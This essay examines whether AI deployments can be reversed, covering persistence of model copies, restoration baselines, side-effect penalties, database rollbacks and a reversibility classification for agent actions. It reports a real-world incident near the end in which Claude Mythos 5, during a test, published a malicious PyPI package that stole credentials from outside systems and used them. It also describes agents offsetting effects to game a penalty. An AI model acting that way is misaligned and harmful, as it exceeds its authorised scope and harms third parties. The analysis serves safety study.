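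Destroying 99% of the packages in a nuclear waste store would remove about 99% of the hazard, but deleting 99% of a model's copies would not, because each surviving copy is complete and its owner can duplicate it. If ten of 1,000 copies survived and every owner, including new ones, made one new copy a month, there would be more than 1,000 copies again after seven months. As long as one copy is on a public website, everyone who wants the model can still get it. Similar copying already happens on Hugging Face. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each altered model in its count 2.4 times on average, so copies persisted even if someone removed the original.

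Removing some copies of a model can still reduce the number of people who use it, because most people don't search very hard. Bengio and colleagues say that recall is impossible, but that takedowns by sites like Hugging Face put a significant barrier in the way of many casual malicious users. A determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

Removing the most-used copies of a model matters more than removing as many copies as possible. A copy on a popular website may serve thousands of people, while a copy on an external drive in a cupboard serves nobody. If there were one copy on a website and 999 on unused drives, deleting the website's copy could cut off nearly all the users, although it would remove only 0.1% of the copies. OctoAI's experience shows that a takedown can also draw attention to the model, at least for a while.

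How much harm is prevented by reducing the number of users depends on the kind of harm. If copies of a hospital assistant that gives bad doses remain in use, the damage grows roughly with the number of doctors who consult them, so cutting users by 99% prevents most of it. But a single capable user may be enough to attack a power grid with a model. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that misuse is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Those groups are also the least likely to give up when a download link is removed. The case for partial removal is therefore strongest for common, small harms and weakest for the catastrophic ones that people usually have in mind when they ask whether a release can be reversed.

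### Proving that nothing is left

Even if a developer deleted every copy of a model, it would have trouble showing that it had. Achille and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee about removing data from a model. A deterministic guarantee lets a developer say that the data categorically did not affect the model, while a probabilistic one lets it say only that the effect is essentially zero. This distinction also applies well to removing a model from the world.

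One way to provide a deterministic guarantee is to combine the answers of many small models, each trained on a separate portion of the data. If one portion turns out to be improper, the developer drops the model trained on it. The other models never saw that data, so the developer doesn't need to search them for traces of it. The drawback is that many small models tend to be less accurate than one large one.

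Suppose a developer has only ever stored a model in encrypted form, with the key locked inside a few hardware devices that won't release it. Destroying the devices makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies the developer doesn't know about. It does not affect unencrypted copies. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an employee or intruder who copied them at that moment would have a version that no longer needs the key. The developer also has to set this up before deployment, since encrypting the weights afterwards does nothing about unencrypted copies already in circulation.

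Without such an arrangement, the developer has to search for copies, and a search can only lower the estimated chance that one remains. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a copy exists outside its control. It runs a search that would find such a copy nine times out of ten, and finds nothing. The chance that a copy exists is now 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. This result depends entirely on the nine-in-ten figure, which may be fair for copies on public websites. But an internet search cannot find a drive in a cupboard, so finding nothing online is not evidence that no such drive exists.

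The contractor in the hospital example can't offer much better proof. It can wipe its server in front of the company's engineers, but that accounts for only one copy. A signed statement that no other copies exist is still useful, because the company could sue the contractor if one turned up.

A developer can also be 99% sure that each of 1,000 copies is gone and yet almost certain that at least one remains. Achille and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single piece of data has more than a negligible effect on the model. The guarantee can be strong for one item, but for a large group of related items it can weaken until it provides no protection.

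A developer can sometimes show that it has removed every copy of a closed model, but can almost never show this for a published one. If a hosted model's weights sat on a known set of machines and a complete log recorded every access, the developer can come close to guaranteeing that no copy remains. For published weights, no one can honestly report more than which copies they found and where they looked.

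### Erasing the model but keeping the recipe

Suppose the hospital's supplier finds and deletes every copy of the dosing assistant, including the contractor's, and we know for certain that no copy or derivative is left. The supplier still has the training data, the code and its notes on how it trained the model, so it could build the assistant again for a known price.

Removal is complete by the definition used here, because nobody can run the assistant today. But the company could be running something very similar again within months, so it seems odd to say the model is gone for good.

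The value of removing every copy of a model depends on how much it would cost to rebuild. Suppose a company made a medical assistant by training an open-weight model further on medical text, for $20,000. It could easily afford to do this again, so removal would be little more than a delay. If it had built a leading general-purpose model from scratch, for $200 million, rebuilding would take a deliberate decision by people who control a large budget. But if a copy were left over, one engineer could start it up without knowing that anything was wrong with it.

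Removing every copy of a model mainly raises the cost of bringing it back, from almost nothing to the cost of training it again. The retraining cost changes over time. If it halved every year as chips and methods improved, the $200 million model would cost about $6 million to rebuild after five years. It could also rise, since some of what a team knows about training a model is never written down and is lost when its members leave.

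A rebuilt model would not be quite the same as the original. Achille and colleagues report that small disturbances in training, even with the same data, can produce a model that behaves differently enough to break the systems that depend on it. They raise this as a problem for companies that need to retrain a model without upsetting their customers. A fault that was an accident of one training run may not come back, but if the assistant overdosed patients because its training data contained too few people with weak kidneys, a model rebuilt from the same data will probably overdose them too.

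It seems clearer to define removal as destroying every copy of a model, without requiring that the recipe for training it be destroyed too, and to state separately what rebuilding the model would cost and who could pay for it. The training data may be useful for other purposes, and nobody can delete what the engineers remember. For a closed model, only one company may be able to rebuild it. Some developers, however, publish the data and training code along with the weights, so anyone with enough money and computing power could rebuild their models even if every copy of the weights were gone.

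Other developers may also build a model with similar abilities without the original's training recipe. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A developer can reasonably hope that removing a model also removes a fault peculiar to it, but if the developer removes a leading model because of its capabilities, someone will probably publish another with similar abilities before long.

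## Restoring the world, and which state counts as restored

Deleting every copy of the hospital assistant would not help a patient whose chart still lists the wrong dose. Restoration means undoing effects like this one, and anyone who promises it has to say which state the world should return to.

### Time does not run back

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins by noting that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time is linear. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. A couple who divorce will still have been married. By this standard nobody can reverse any deployment, since the hospital will always have used the assistant for a month.

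Sunstein explains that the more narrowly we describe a decision, the less of it anyone can undo. A government that builds a highway in May can later tear it up and free the land for something else, but it can't change how it used the land in May.

A claim of restoration therefore needs a list of the features that matter. For the hospital, these might be the doses patients take, what is in their charts, how healthy they are, and whether the doctors can still set a dose unaided. The list can leave out the date and the electricity the servers used. It can also be too loose. If the only item were "the hospital is treating patients," which was true the whole time, the company could satisfy the list without restoring anything.

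The word "irreversible" also changes meaning between fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. If a patient bleeds, receives a transfusion and recovers completely, a physicist would call the bleed irreversible, like almost any physical process. Her doctor would call it reversible because she is as healthy as before. An economist would call the cost of the transfusion irreversible because the hospital can't get the money back. People who ask whether an AI release can be reversed presumably want something like the doctor's answer, which depends on what counts as healthy.

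### Losses that nothing replaces

Sunstein thinks environmentalists call a change irreversible when it is lasting, fairly large and for the worse, not merely because time has passed. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions against it. He separates the concern for keeping options open while knowledge improves from the concern about losing something unique, for which neither money nor a similar object is a real substitute.

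A unique thing need not be infinitely valuable. People will pay only a limited sum to protect a species or see their friends, but Sunstein argues that they don't regard the species or the friendship as interchangeable with that money. His example is a wild river that people value partly for its origins and history. An artificial watercourse in the same place would not be an adequate substitute, however similar it looked.

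AI makes this kind of case more common, because a model can produce very good replacements. For example, an agent clearing space on a family's computer might delete the only photograph of a great-grandmother. A relative then describes it to an image model, which produces a picture that nobody in the family could tell from the original. The new picture restores what they lost if they wanted a picture on the wall that looks like her, but if they wanted an image that a camera made while she stood in front of it, no image model can bring that back.

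Everything is unique if we look closely enough. Sunstein notes that even a destroyed refrigerator is gone forever, but its owner buys another and thinks no more about it. Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on what people value as well as on the object, and Sunstein admits that this conception is hard to turn into a rule. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that even when something can be done about a loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough. An engineer can confirm that there is a picture in the folder again, but only the family can judge whether it is an adequate replacement.

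### Three baselines

Even with an agreed list of features, we need a baseline to compare them with. Suppose that when the assistant arrived, doctors gave the wrong dose to 8 of every 100 patients with weak kidneys. The hospital had been about to add a second check by a pharmacist, which would have cut the figure to 3, but it dropped the plan because the assistant seemed to make the check unnecessary. With the assistant, the figure rose to 20, and it returned to 8 after the company switched the assistant off.

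The error rate has been restored to its level at release, but not to what it would be now if the release had never happened. In that case, 5 fewer patients in every 100 would get the wrong dose.

A third baseline is the present world without the harm. The doctors may also have learned a useful habit from the assistant, such as asking patients about herbal remedies that thin the blood. If the hospital didn't have that habit at release and wouldn't have acquired it otherwise, restoring either of the first two baselines would mean erasing it. Under the third, the hospital keeps it.

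The world at release is the easiest baseline to check, because a hospital can save a copy of its charts on the first morning and compare later charts with it. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Patients age, a nurse retires, and the health service recommends a better drug. A hospital that strictly restored its release-day state would have to stop using the better drug.

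Using the world without the release as the standard for restoration works well here, because the better drug would have arrived anyway. Unfortunately, nobody can observe that world. The figure of 3 in the example is assumed, and a real hospital would have to guess it from the plan it abandoned.

This baseline also gives a strange result when someone else would have caused the same harm. If a rival would have sold the hospital an assistant with the same fault, roughly the same patients would have bled, so by this measure the company has almost nothing to restore, even if a patient is still on the wrong dose.

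The third baseline, the present without the harm, avoids this problem in the case of the wrong dose. The dose is wrong even if someone else would have recommended it, and the chart shows that this assistant did. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm and trace it to the model. Tracing is easy for a single prescription. A diffuse effect, such as a change in how carefully doctors read charts, is hard to trace without asking how they would have read them otherwise, so in such cases this baseline still depends on a hypothetical world.

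### The Chorzów factory

International law has had a standard for restoration since 1928. In July 1922, Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, from two German companies. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found that this broke a convention protecting German-owned businesses in the region. Both governments agreed that Poland could not practicably return the factory, so the Court had to decide what Poland owed instead. Its 1928 judgment says that the country at fault must undo the effects of its unlawful act as completely as it can and bring about "the situation which would, in all probability, have existed" without the act.

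The Court held that Poland's debt was not necessarily limited to the factory's value on the day Poland took it, plus interest. That limit would suit a lawful purchase in which only the payment was missing, and it would make an unlawful seizure cost no more than a lawful one. A similar argument applies to the hospital. If the company only has to restore the world as it was on release day, the hospital bears the loss of everything it missed in the meantime, including the pharmacist's check.

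To find out what would have happened, the Court then asked experts for the factory's value in 1922 and its probable profits or losses since. It also asked what the factory would be worth by then if the two companies had kept it, either much as it was or developed like their similar plants. One of the companies ran a comparable factory at Piesteritz, and the Court thought this made the question considerably less hypothetical. It conceded that the valuation was difficult because so much time had passed and both the factory and the industry had changed, so it wanted estimates by several methods. It called the harm that competition from Chorzów might have done to the companies' other factories "contingent and indeterminate" and refused to award anything for it.

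The two governments settled in November 1928, before the experts had finished, and the Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) closed the case the following May. The most famous statement of the standard therefore comes from a case in which the Court never put a figure on the world that would have existed.

For AI, the most useful part of the judgment seems to be its search for a comparable case like Piesteritz. If one hospital used the assistant and a similar one nearby did not, the second hospital's results are decent evidence of how the first would have fared without it. The method works much less well for a model as widely used as Fable 5, because any firm or school an investigator picked for comparison might also have used it or dealt with people who did.

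The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, gave full reparation and restitution different aims in its 2001 articles on the responsibility of states. Full reparation still aims at the world as it would be without the wrongful act. Restitution, the first form of reparation, means re-establishing the situation that existed before the act. The Commission preferred this definition of restitution because it requires an assessment of facts and no "hypothetical inquiry" into what would have happened otherwise. Compensation then covers the damage that restitution does not repair.

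A similar division would suit the hospital. The company could first restore the charts to their earlier state, which anyone can check, and then argue separately about what the patients lost. But the narrow definition involves more hypotheticals than the Commission suggests, because it covers only changes that someone can trace to the wrongful act. A chart that a doctor corrected for other reasons, for example, should stay corrected.

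The Commission also limits restitution. A state need not make it if it is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The rights of third parties can also prevent it. In a dispute over forests in Central Rhodopia, the claimant did not get them back, partly because other people had since acquired rights to them. The same difficulty arises with AI outputs. A programmer who built a product in good faith on code that Fable 5 wrote has a reasonable claim to keep it, even if someone wants every trace of the model removed. These rules concern unlawful acts by states, and releasing a model may break no law, but both cases raise the question of what "putting things back" means.

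### Sushi, vases and a formula

AI researchers ran into the choice of baseline when they tried to train agents not to cause needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. At every step they subtracted a penalty, so that the agent received

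reward − β × d

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets how much that matters. A suitable β makes an agent walk around a vase instead of through it, because the time saved is worth less than the penalty. It still lets an agent break eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large.

To measure d, the team at DeepMind asked which states of the world the agent could still reach. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the world is already in y and 0 if y is out of reach. If steps cost something, R shrinks by a fixed factor with each step needed. Relative reachability is then

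d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. In words, d is the average amount by which states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

A toy version of the hospital has four states, since the doctors have either kept or lost the skill of setting doses, and the charts are either right or wrong. One step can correct the charts, make them wrong or make the doctors lose the skill, but no step can bring the skill back. Each step multiplies R by 0.9. The baseline is the state in which the doctors have the skill and the charts are right.

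| State x | R from the baseline | R once the charts are wrong | R once the charts are wrong and the skill is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill kept, charts right | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Skill kept, charts wrong | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Skill lost, charts right | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Skill lost, charts wrong | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If only the charts are wrong, d is (0.1 + 0 + 0.09 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.05. If the doctors have also lost the skill, d is (1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.48, ten times as much. A cruder measure would count only how hard it is to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

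They then compared three baselines in very small simulated worlds. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, which corresponds to the world at release. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room on an unrelated errand. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. It scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted. A company that used the hospital on release day as its baseline would have a similar incentive to keep the better drug out.

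The inaction baseline is the world if the agent had never acted, which corresponds to the world without the release. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats in that world too. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every moment it stays intact counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent rewarded for saving a patient who would otherwise have died could have the same incentive to let the patient die afterwards.

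The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each action, when it acts, so it gains nothing by offsetting the effect later. Some harm is delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks two steps later. To catch this, the researchers ran both worlds forward with the agent idle and compared the outcomes. With this baseline and relative reachability, the agent avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase tests, and in a third test where a careless agent pushes a box permanently into a corner.

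Krakovna and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, which the crash would have spilled anyway. Similarly, if a hospital has let its pharmacists go, switching the assistant off today would cause many dosing errors, so the errors the assistant causes today may look like no loss. The baseline also includes past damage, since yesterday's wrong prescriptions are already part of the world in which the agent skips today's action. It can therefore help people decide what to do next, but not what to restore.

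These tests used grids of a few squares, and the program had a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing. Nobody has such a simulator for a hospital, so although the experiments are good evidence about which behaviour each baseline rewards, they don't make it any easier to estimate what the world would be like if a model had not been released.

### Irreversible for whom

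Whether a change can be undone also depends on the party. A ministry may be able to undo in a minute what the person affected can never undo. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines a change as irreversible for a particular party when three conditions hold. The party can expect the effects to last for its lifetime or longer. It lacks, and can't acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them. And the change either destroys something the party has reason to consider non-substitutable, or creates something it has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

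Suppose a ministry uses a model to detect forged residence permits. The model wrongly flags the permit of a 60-year-old woman who has lived in the country since she was 20. An official accepts the result, and the ministry cancels her permit and deports her. The ministry can reissue the permit in an afternoon, so from its point of view the change is reversible.

For the woman, the error may not be reversible. The decision has no end date, so she can expect it to last for the rest of her life, and she can't issue permits herself. She has also lost daily life with her children and grandchildren in their town, and she has good reason to think that nothing elsewhere would replace it. The ministry can truthfully tell parliament that the model's errors are reversible, but that would not comfort her.

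If she can appeal to a court she can afford and has a realistic chance of winning, she can get the means to undo the decision, and it is no longer irreversible for her. A right of appeal can therefore make a deployment more reversible without any change to the model.

Pols and Romijn argue that when a government could repeal a law but the people living under it can't, policy-makers should treat the law as permanent unless it has an explicit expiry date. That seems a sensible default for the permit too, even though the ministry might correct the mistake by itself, although a ministry that regularly found and fixed its own errors would deserve some credit for it. Even if she gets the permit back after three years, she has still lost those years. If her husband died in the meantime, no government can let her attend the funeral. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible when all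 of humanity together could not undo it.

The definition also separates a substitute from compensation. In a borrowed example, a loaf of bread may make up for the loss of a glass of water, but it won't quench anyone's thirst. Someone who receives a payment from the ministry may well be glad of it, but the payment is compensation and doesn't replace what they lost.

Withdrawing a model can be irreversible for some people. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users who thought of it as a companion could not bring it back, though OpenAI could. It is debatable whether those users had reason to consider it irreplaceable or only felt that it was.

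### The cure

A thought experiment suggests that people would not always want to restore more of the world's earlier state. A company hosts a research model, and chemists use it to find a drug for a fatal kidney disease in children. Hospitals cure 3,000 children with the drug. The company then discovers that the model has also been helping strangers make a poison, so it withdraws the model and deletes every copy.

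Restoring the world as it was at release would mean taking the drug away and making the chemists forget how to produce it. Restoring the world as it would be had the release never happened would be worse, because many of the cured children would be dead. Nobody wants either outcome. If reversal must include undoing the cure, then the company failed to reverse its release because the children are still alive, and it ought to regret that failure.

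It is more sensible to limit restoration to undesirable effects, as Bergen does in his second condition for a reversible technology. The company should then try to undo what the poisoners did and leave the drug alone. This favours the present without the harm as the baseline. Comparing the present with the world as it would have been without the release still helps to identify what the model caused, but recreating that world is no longer the goal.

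Undoing only the unintended effects would not work. The company may never have thought about kidney disease, in which case the cure was unintended too, and this rule would undo it along with the poison.

Relative reachability also goes wrong here. If the drug wiped the disease out, every state that contains the disease would become unreachable. The formula would count each of them as a loss, because it gives a world with dying children the same weight as any other. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. Giving zero weight to the states that contain the disease would remove the penalty for eradicating it, but somebody has to supply the weights.

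Real effects are often mixed. If the drug leaves some of the children partly deaf, Pols and Romijn would call it an irreversible harm for those children as well as a benefit, because on their definition one harmful effect is enough. They use the label to call for closer attention, without implying that anyone must prevent or undo the change. That seems right here, since doctors should do what they can about the hearing loss and keep prescribing the drug.

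### Whose idea of undesirable?

If restoration covers only undesirable effects, whether a release has been reversed depends on what people find undesirable, and they disagree. Suppose that many members of a strict church talked to a model about their doubts, and 10,000 of them left before its provider withdrew it. The elders think the departures were a serious harm, while most of those who left are very glad they did. The two groups could agree on every fact, including that the model caused the departures, and still disagree about whether anything remains to be undone. A company could also exploit the vagueness of "undesirable" by calling whatever it had failed to undo a benefit, then claiming to have reversed the release.

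One reply is that every notion of restoration depends on values. A value-free notion would require bringing back everything, which Sunstein's point about time rules out. When we require the patients' health to be restored but not the date, we are judging what matters. The reply is correct, but it shows only that some values are unavoidable, which doesn't make the dispute about the church any easier to settle.

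People also largely agree about many effects. Hardly anyone would defend a wrong dose, a death by poisoning or the theft of someone's savings, so a company that promised to undo such effects would be making a definite promise. But a very widely used model may have its largest effects on work, politics and belief, where people disagree most.

On Pols and Romijn's approach, the release may be reversed for some parties and not others. It may be reversed for patients whose charts are correct again, but not for the elders. Pols and Romijn also ask what a party has reason to consider harmful. This test is meant to require more than a complaint, but it doesn't require much more. A firm that sold dialysis machines to children with the kidney disease has every reason to consider the cure harmful to itself. The firm surely has no claim to get its customers back, but that is a separate moral question.

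The most useful approach is to report the facts separately from any judgment about whether the release was reversed. The provider, or preferably someone independent, lists what the model changed and what remains: 40 charts still wrong, 3,000 children cured, 10,000 people who have not gone back to their church. Readers can then apply their own values to the list. Whoever compiles it has to choose what to include and will sometimes choose wrongly. But a church elder who thinks the provider has left the worst effect in place can at least point to the line where it appears, which he could not do if the provider had said only that the release was reversed.

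## Ways of undoing what a model has done

After listing what a model changed, people still have to decide what to do about each change. Bergen describes four strategies for undoing a technology's consequences: remediation, reconstruction, containment and compensation. He ranks them in that order by how close each comes to going back in time and starting over, which he accepts is impossible.

### Bergen's four strategies

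In remediation, people remove the source of the problem and let the affected system recover on its own. If the hospital assistant has put a patient on too much blood thinner, a nurse can stop the drug, and the patient's body will clear what is left. Bergen puts this first because it seems to need the least intervention.

Reconstruction means withdrawing the model and then having someone rebuild the earlier state. If a model entered wrong doses in patients' charts, for example, a pharmacist has to go through the charts and enter the right ones.

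Containment leaves the source of harm in place and protects people from it. Suppose a visitor got the assistant to explain how to exploit a flaw in the hospital's drug pumps and then posted the explanation online. The hospital can't make strangers delete or forget it, but it can disconnect the pumps from the network.

Compensation is for harm that people can't even contain. The company pays the family of the patient who died.

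The hospital would need all four, and Bergen expects people to combine them. Whatever remediation can't fix is left to reconstruction, and so on down the list. He adds that developers have to prepare for this while designing the technology. The pharmacist can restore the charts much more easily if the software kept the earlier versions.

### Removing the source

Only remediation and reconstruction remove the source of the problem. A hospital that relies on containment has to keep its barrier up for as long as the hazard lasts, and one new employee can defeat it by plugging a pump back in. Compensation puts up no barrier, so a company that paid every injured patient but left the assistant running would have to keep paying as more patients were injured.

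Bergen considers whether burying nuclear waste might count as remediation, since the radioactivity decays by itself. He concludes that it doesn't, because nobody is actively eliminating the waste and it stays dangerous for far longer than any institution has lasted. A system's own recovery therefore counts only if it happens within a period that matters to the people affected.

The source isn't always obvious. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw in the pumps, the explanation is still online but no longer works on them. This is containment if the source was the explanation, and elimination if it was the flaw. The sensible test seems to be whether harm would continue if everyone now stopped paying attention. After the repair it wouldn't, so the repair eliminated the source.

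By the same test, switching off a faulty model but keeping its weights is a form of containment, because the company must keep guarding the files. That may be adequate for a company with good security, but it would be overstating what it has done if it said it had "eliminated the problem."

### Does the order always hold?

Bergen's ranking plausibly reflects how closely each strategy resembles true undoing. It is less reliable as advice, and he grants that other values, such as safety and justice, also matter.

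The patients the assistant harmed had weak kidneys, so their bodies might clear some blood thinners slowly. If a patient was bleeding and an antidote existed, a doctor would give it rather than wait. Giving an antidote is active intervention, so it counts as reconstruction, which ranks below remediation, but it is plainly better for the patient than waiting.

Reconstruction can also be worse than compensation. Suppose a company dismisses a woman because a model wrongly flagged her for fraud, and it discovers the mistake three years later, when she has a job she likes more. Clearing her name and giving her the old job back would come closer to restoring the earlier state, but she would rather have her name cleared and receive compensation.

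Containment often has to happen first, even though it ranks third. The hospital should disconnect the pumps this afternoon, then wait for the repair.

But containing harm hastily can rule out a better remedy later. Bergen's example is partitioning and transmutation, a process still in development that might cut the time nuclear waste stays dangerous to as little as 500 years. By the time it works on a large scale, operators may have sealed the waste underground, some of it set in glass or concrete that makes it hard to process. A company could make a similar mistake with an agent's logs. Deleting logs that contain private medical details prevents a leak, but if they are also the only record of which charts the agent changed, nobody can then correct the charts. The company would do better to lock the logs away until the repairs are complete.

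### Rollbacks and sagas

Database designers have dealt with a small, well-defined version of this problem for decades. When a bank moves £100 from one account to another, its computer subtracts the money from the first and adds it to the second. If the computer crashes in between, £100 disappears. Databases therefore treat the two changes as a single transaction. If anything fails before the end, the database performs a rollback, which restores the values from before the transaction began. Other users normally can't act on the half-finished changes, so nobody else has anything to repair.

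A rollback works only until the database commits the transaction, which makes the changes final and visible to others. In one test in *Can You Undo It?*, a tool for updating a database committed each change before reporting back, so a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to undo.

Long transactions cause a different problem because they lock parts of the database while other users wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or it runs compensating transactions to "amend a partial execution". For example, a travel agency's system might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and the flight.

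Cancelling the flight booking is a new action that offsets the original one. It doesn't undo every effect of the booking, because another customer may have seen in the meantime that the flight was full and taken the train. A rollback would have avoided this, but only by making everyone else wait until the agency had finished.

Despite the name, a compensating transaction isn't compensation in Bergen's sense, because cancelling a booking gets rid of the booking itself.

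### One agent, three actions

Imagine a small theatre that uses an agent for office work. The manager asks it to move Friday's lighting check to Saturday, but it moves the whole show by mistake. It changes the date in the schedule file, pays a lighting firm a £900 deposit for Saturday, and emails the new date to forty ticket holders. The manager notices an hour later.

The file is the easiest to fix. If the theatre saved a copy before the agent edited it, a rollback restores the Friday date in seconds. But during that hour a colleague added the bar staff's shifts to the same file, and restoring the old copy erases them. A compensating edit changes only the date, so it keeps the shifts. If the colleague planned the shifts around a Saturday show, they are now wrong, and neither method corrects them.

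A rollback would not recover the payment. The theatre could restore its own accounts to how they stood that morning, but the money is in the lighting firm's bank, so the accounts would show £900 that the theatre doesn't have. The compensating action is a refund. If the firm returns everything, the theatre has its money back, and its bank statement shows both the payment and the refund. If the firm keeps £50 as a cancellation fee, the theatre recovers £850, and if the firm refuses, it recovers nothing.

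Rolling back the theatre's mailbox would make things worse, because it would delete the theatre's own copy of the email and leave forty copies in other people's inboxes. The compensating action is a second email saying that the show is still on Friday. Most people will read it in time, but one has already given her ticket away, and another never opens it and arrives on Saturday to find the doors locked. The theatre can offer both free seats for another show, which is compensation in Bergen's sense.

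A well-designed saga would put the email last, because it has the weakest compensating action, and a failure in an earlier step would then stop the agent before it wrote to anyone. That order wouldn't have helped here, because every step succeeded. An automatic system would have had no partial execution to amend, so somebody had to notice that the agent had carried out the wrong plan.

### Reversibility classes R0 to R4

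*Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, proposes sorting an agent's actions by these differences before the agent acts. It defines five classes, each with a default rule for when the agent should ask permission. The theatre examples are not from the preprint.

| Class | What someone can recover | Default rule | Theatre example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Reading the schedule |
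| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Paying a deposit with a known cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Removing a colleague's access to the accounts |
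| R4, irreversible | Neither the earlier state nor an acceptable equivalent | Never act alone | Emailing the ticket holders |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of old values may meet only the first condition. The email is in R4 because it fails the third. Even if the theatre could delete it from every inbox, anyone who had read it might remember it.

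The evidence for the scheme is mixed. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, with help from AI. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115, or 57%, in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the original labels for only 75 of 148 tools, and he rated 67 of the other 73 as less reversible. They acknowledge that this was not an independent check. They attribute part of the disagreement to a vague boundary between classes. For example, editing a shared calendar might be restorable, unless the notification it sends to colleagues counts as a disclosure.

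They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their rules would have made the agent stop and ask. The rules caught all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes caught 18. The rules caught the other 11 because they treat visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. This was a replay, so it can't show how much harm the rules would prevent in use.

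The recovery experiments are small but more persuasive, because each one tests a specific claim that an action can be undone. In one, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

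Another experiment used Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their code. After the agent saved a version and a colleague saved a later one, the researchers ran the standard undo command, which steps back by one version. The command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

In a third case, the agent created a table in a database and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table also erased that row. A check comparing the database with its state before the agent acted, one possible baseline for restoration, would still have passed.

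The same action can also be reversible on one computer and not on another. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor. Labeling the closing of a tab as "reversible" would therefore be correct for only some users.

The files and drafts were all artificial and chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use. They do support the researchers' conclusion that having an undo command isn't a good enough reason to let an agent act alone.

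Outsiders usually can't tell how well an agent's developers have prepared to recover from its mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, selected for having enough technical detail to inspect. Forty clearly described how the agent used its tools, but only two clearly described how to recover from a mistake. Some developers may have recovery plans that they haven't published.

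The five classes have no clear place for containment. A leaked password and a leaked diagnosis are both disclosures, so both go in R4. But a hospital can make the leaked password useless in a minute by changing it, while it can't change the patient's diagnosis. The label is useful as a warning before the agent acts, but not for deciding what to do after a leak.

### A malicious package on fifteen computers

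A real case from 2026 involved stolen passwords as well as a deleted file. It happened during a test, before any public release, but it affected real computers. The first account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a made-up company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did. The model found instructions for the company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages.

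The package was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. The package sent that company's login credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used the credentials to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks then removed the package.

Anthropic (2026) later said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. It also said the model had used the stolen credentials to reach one company's live database.

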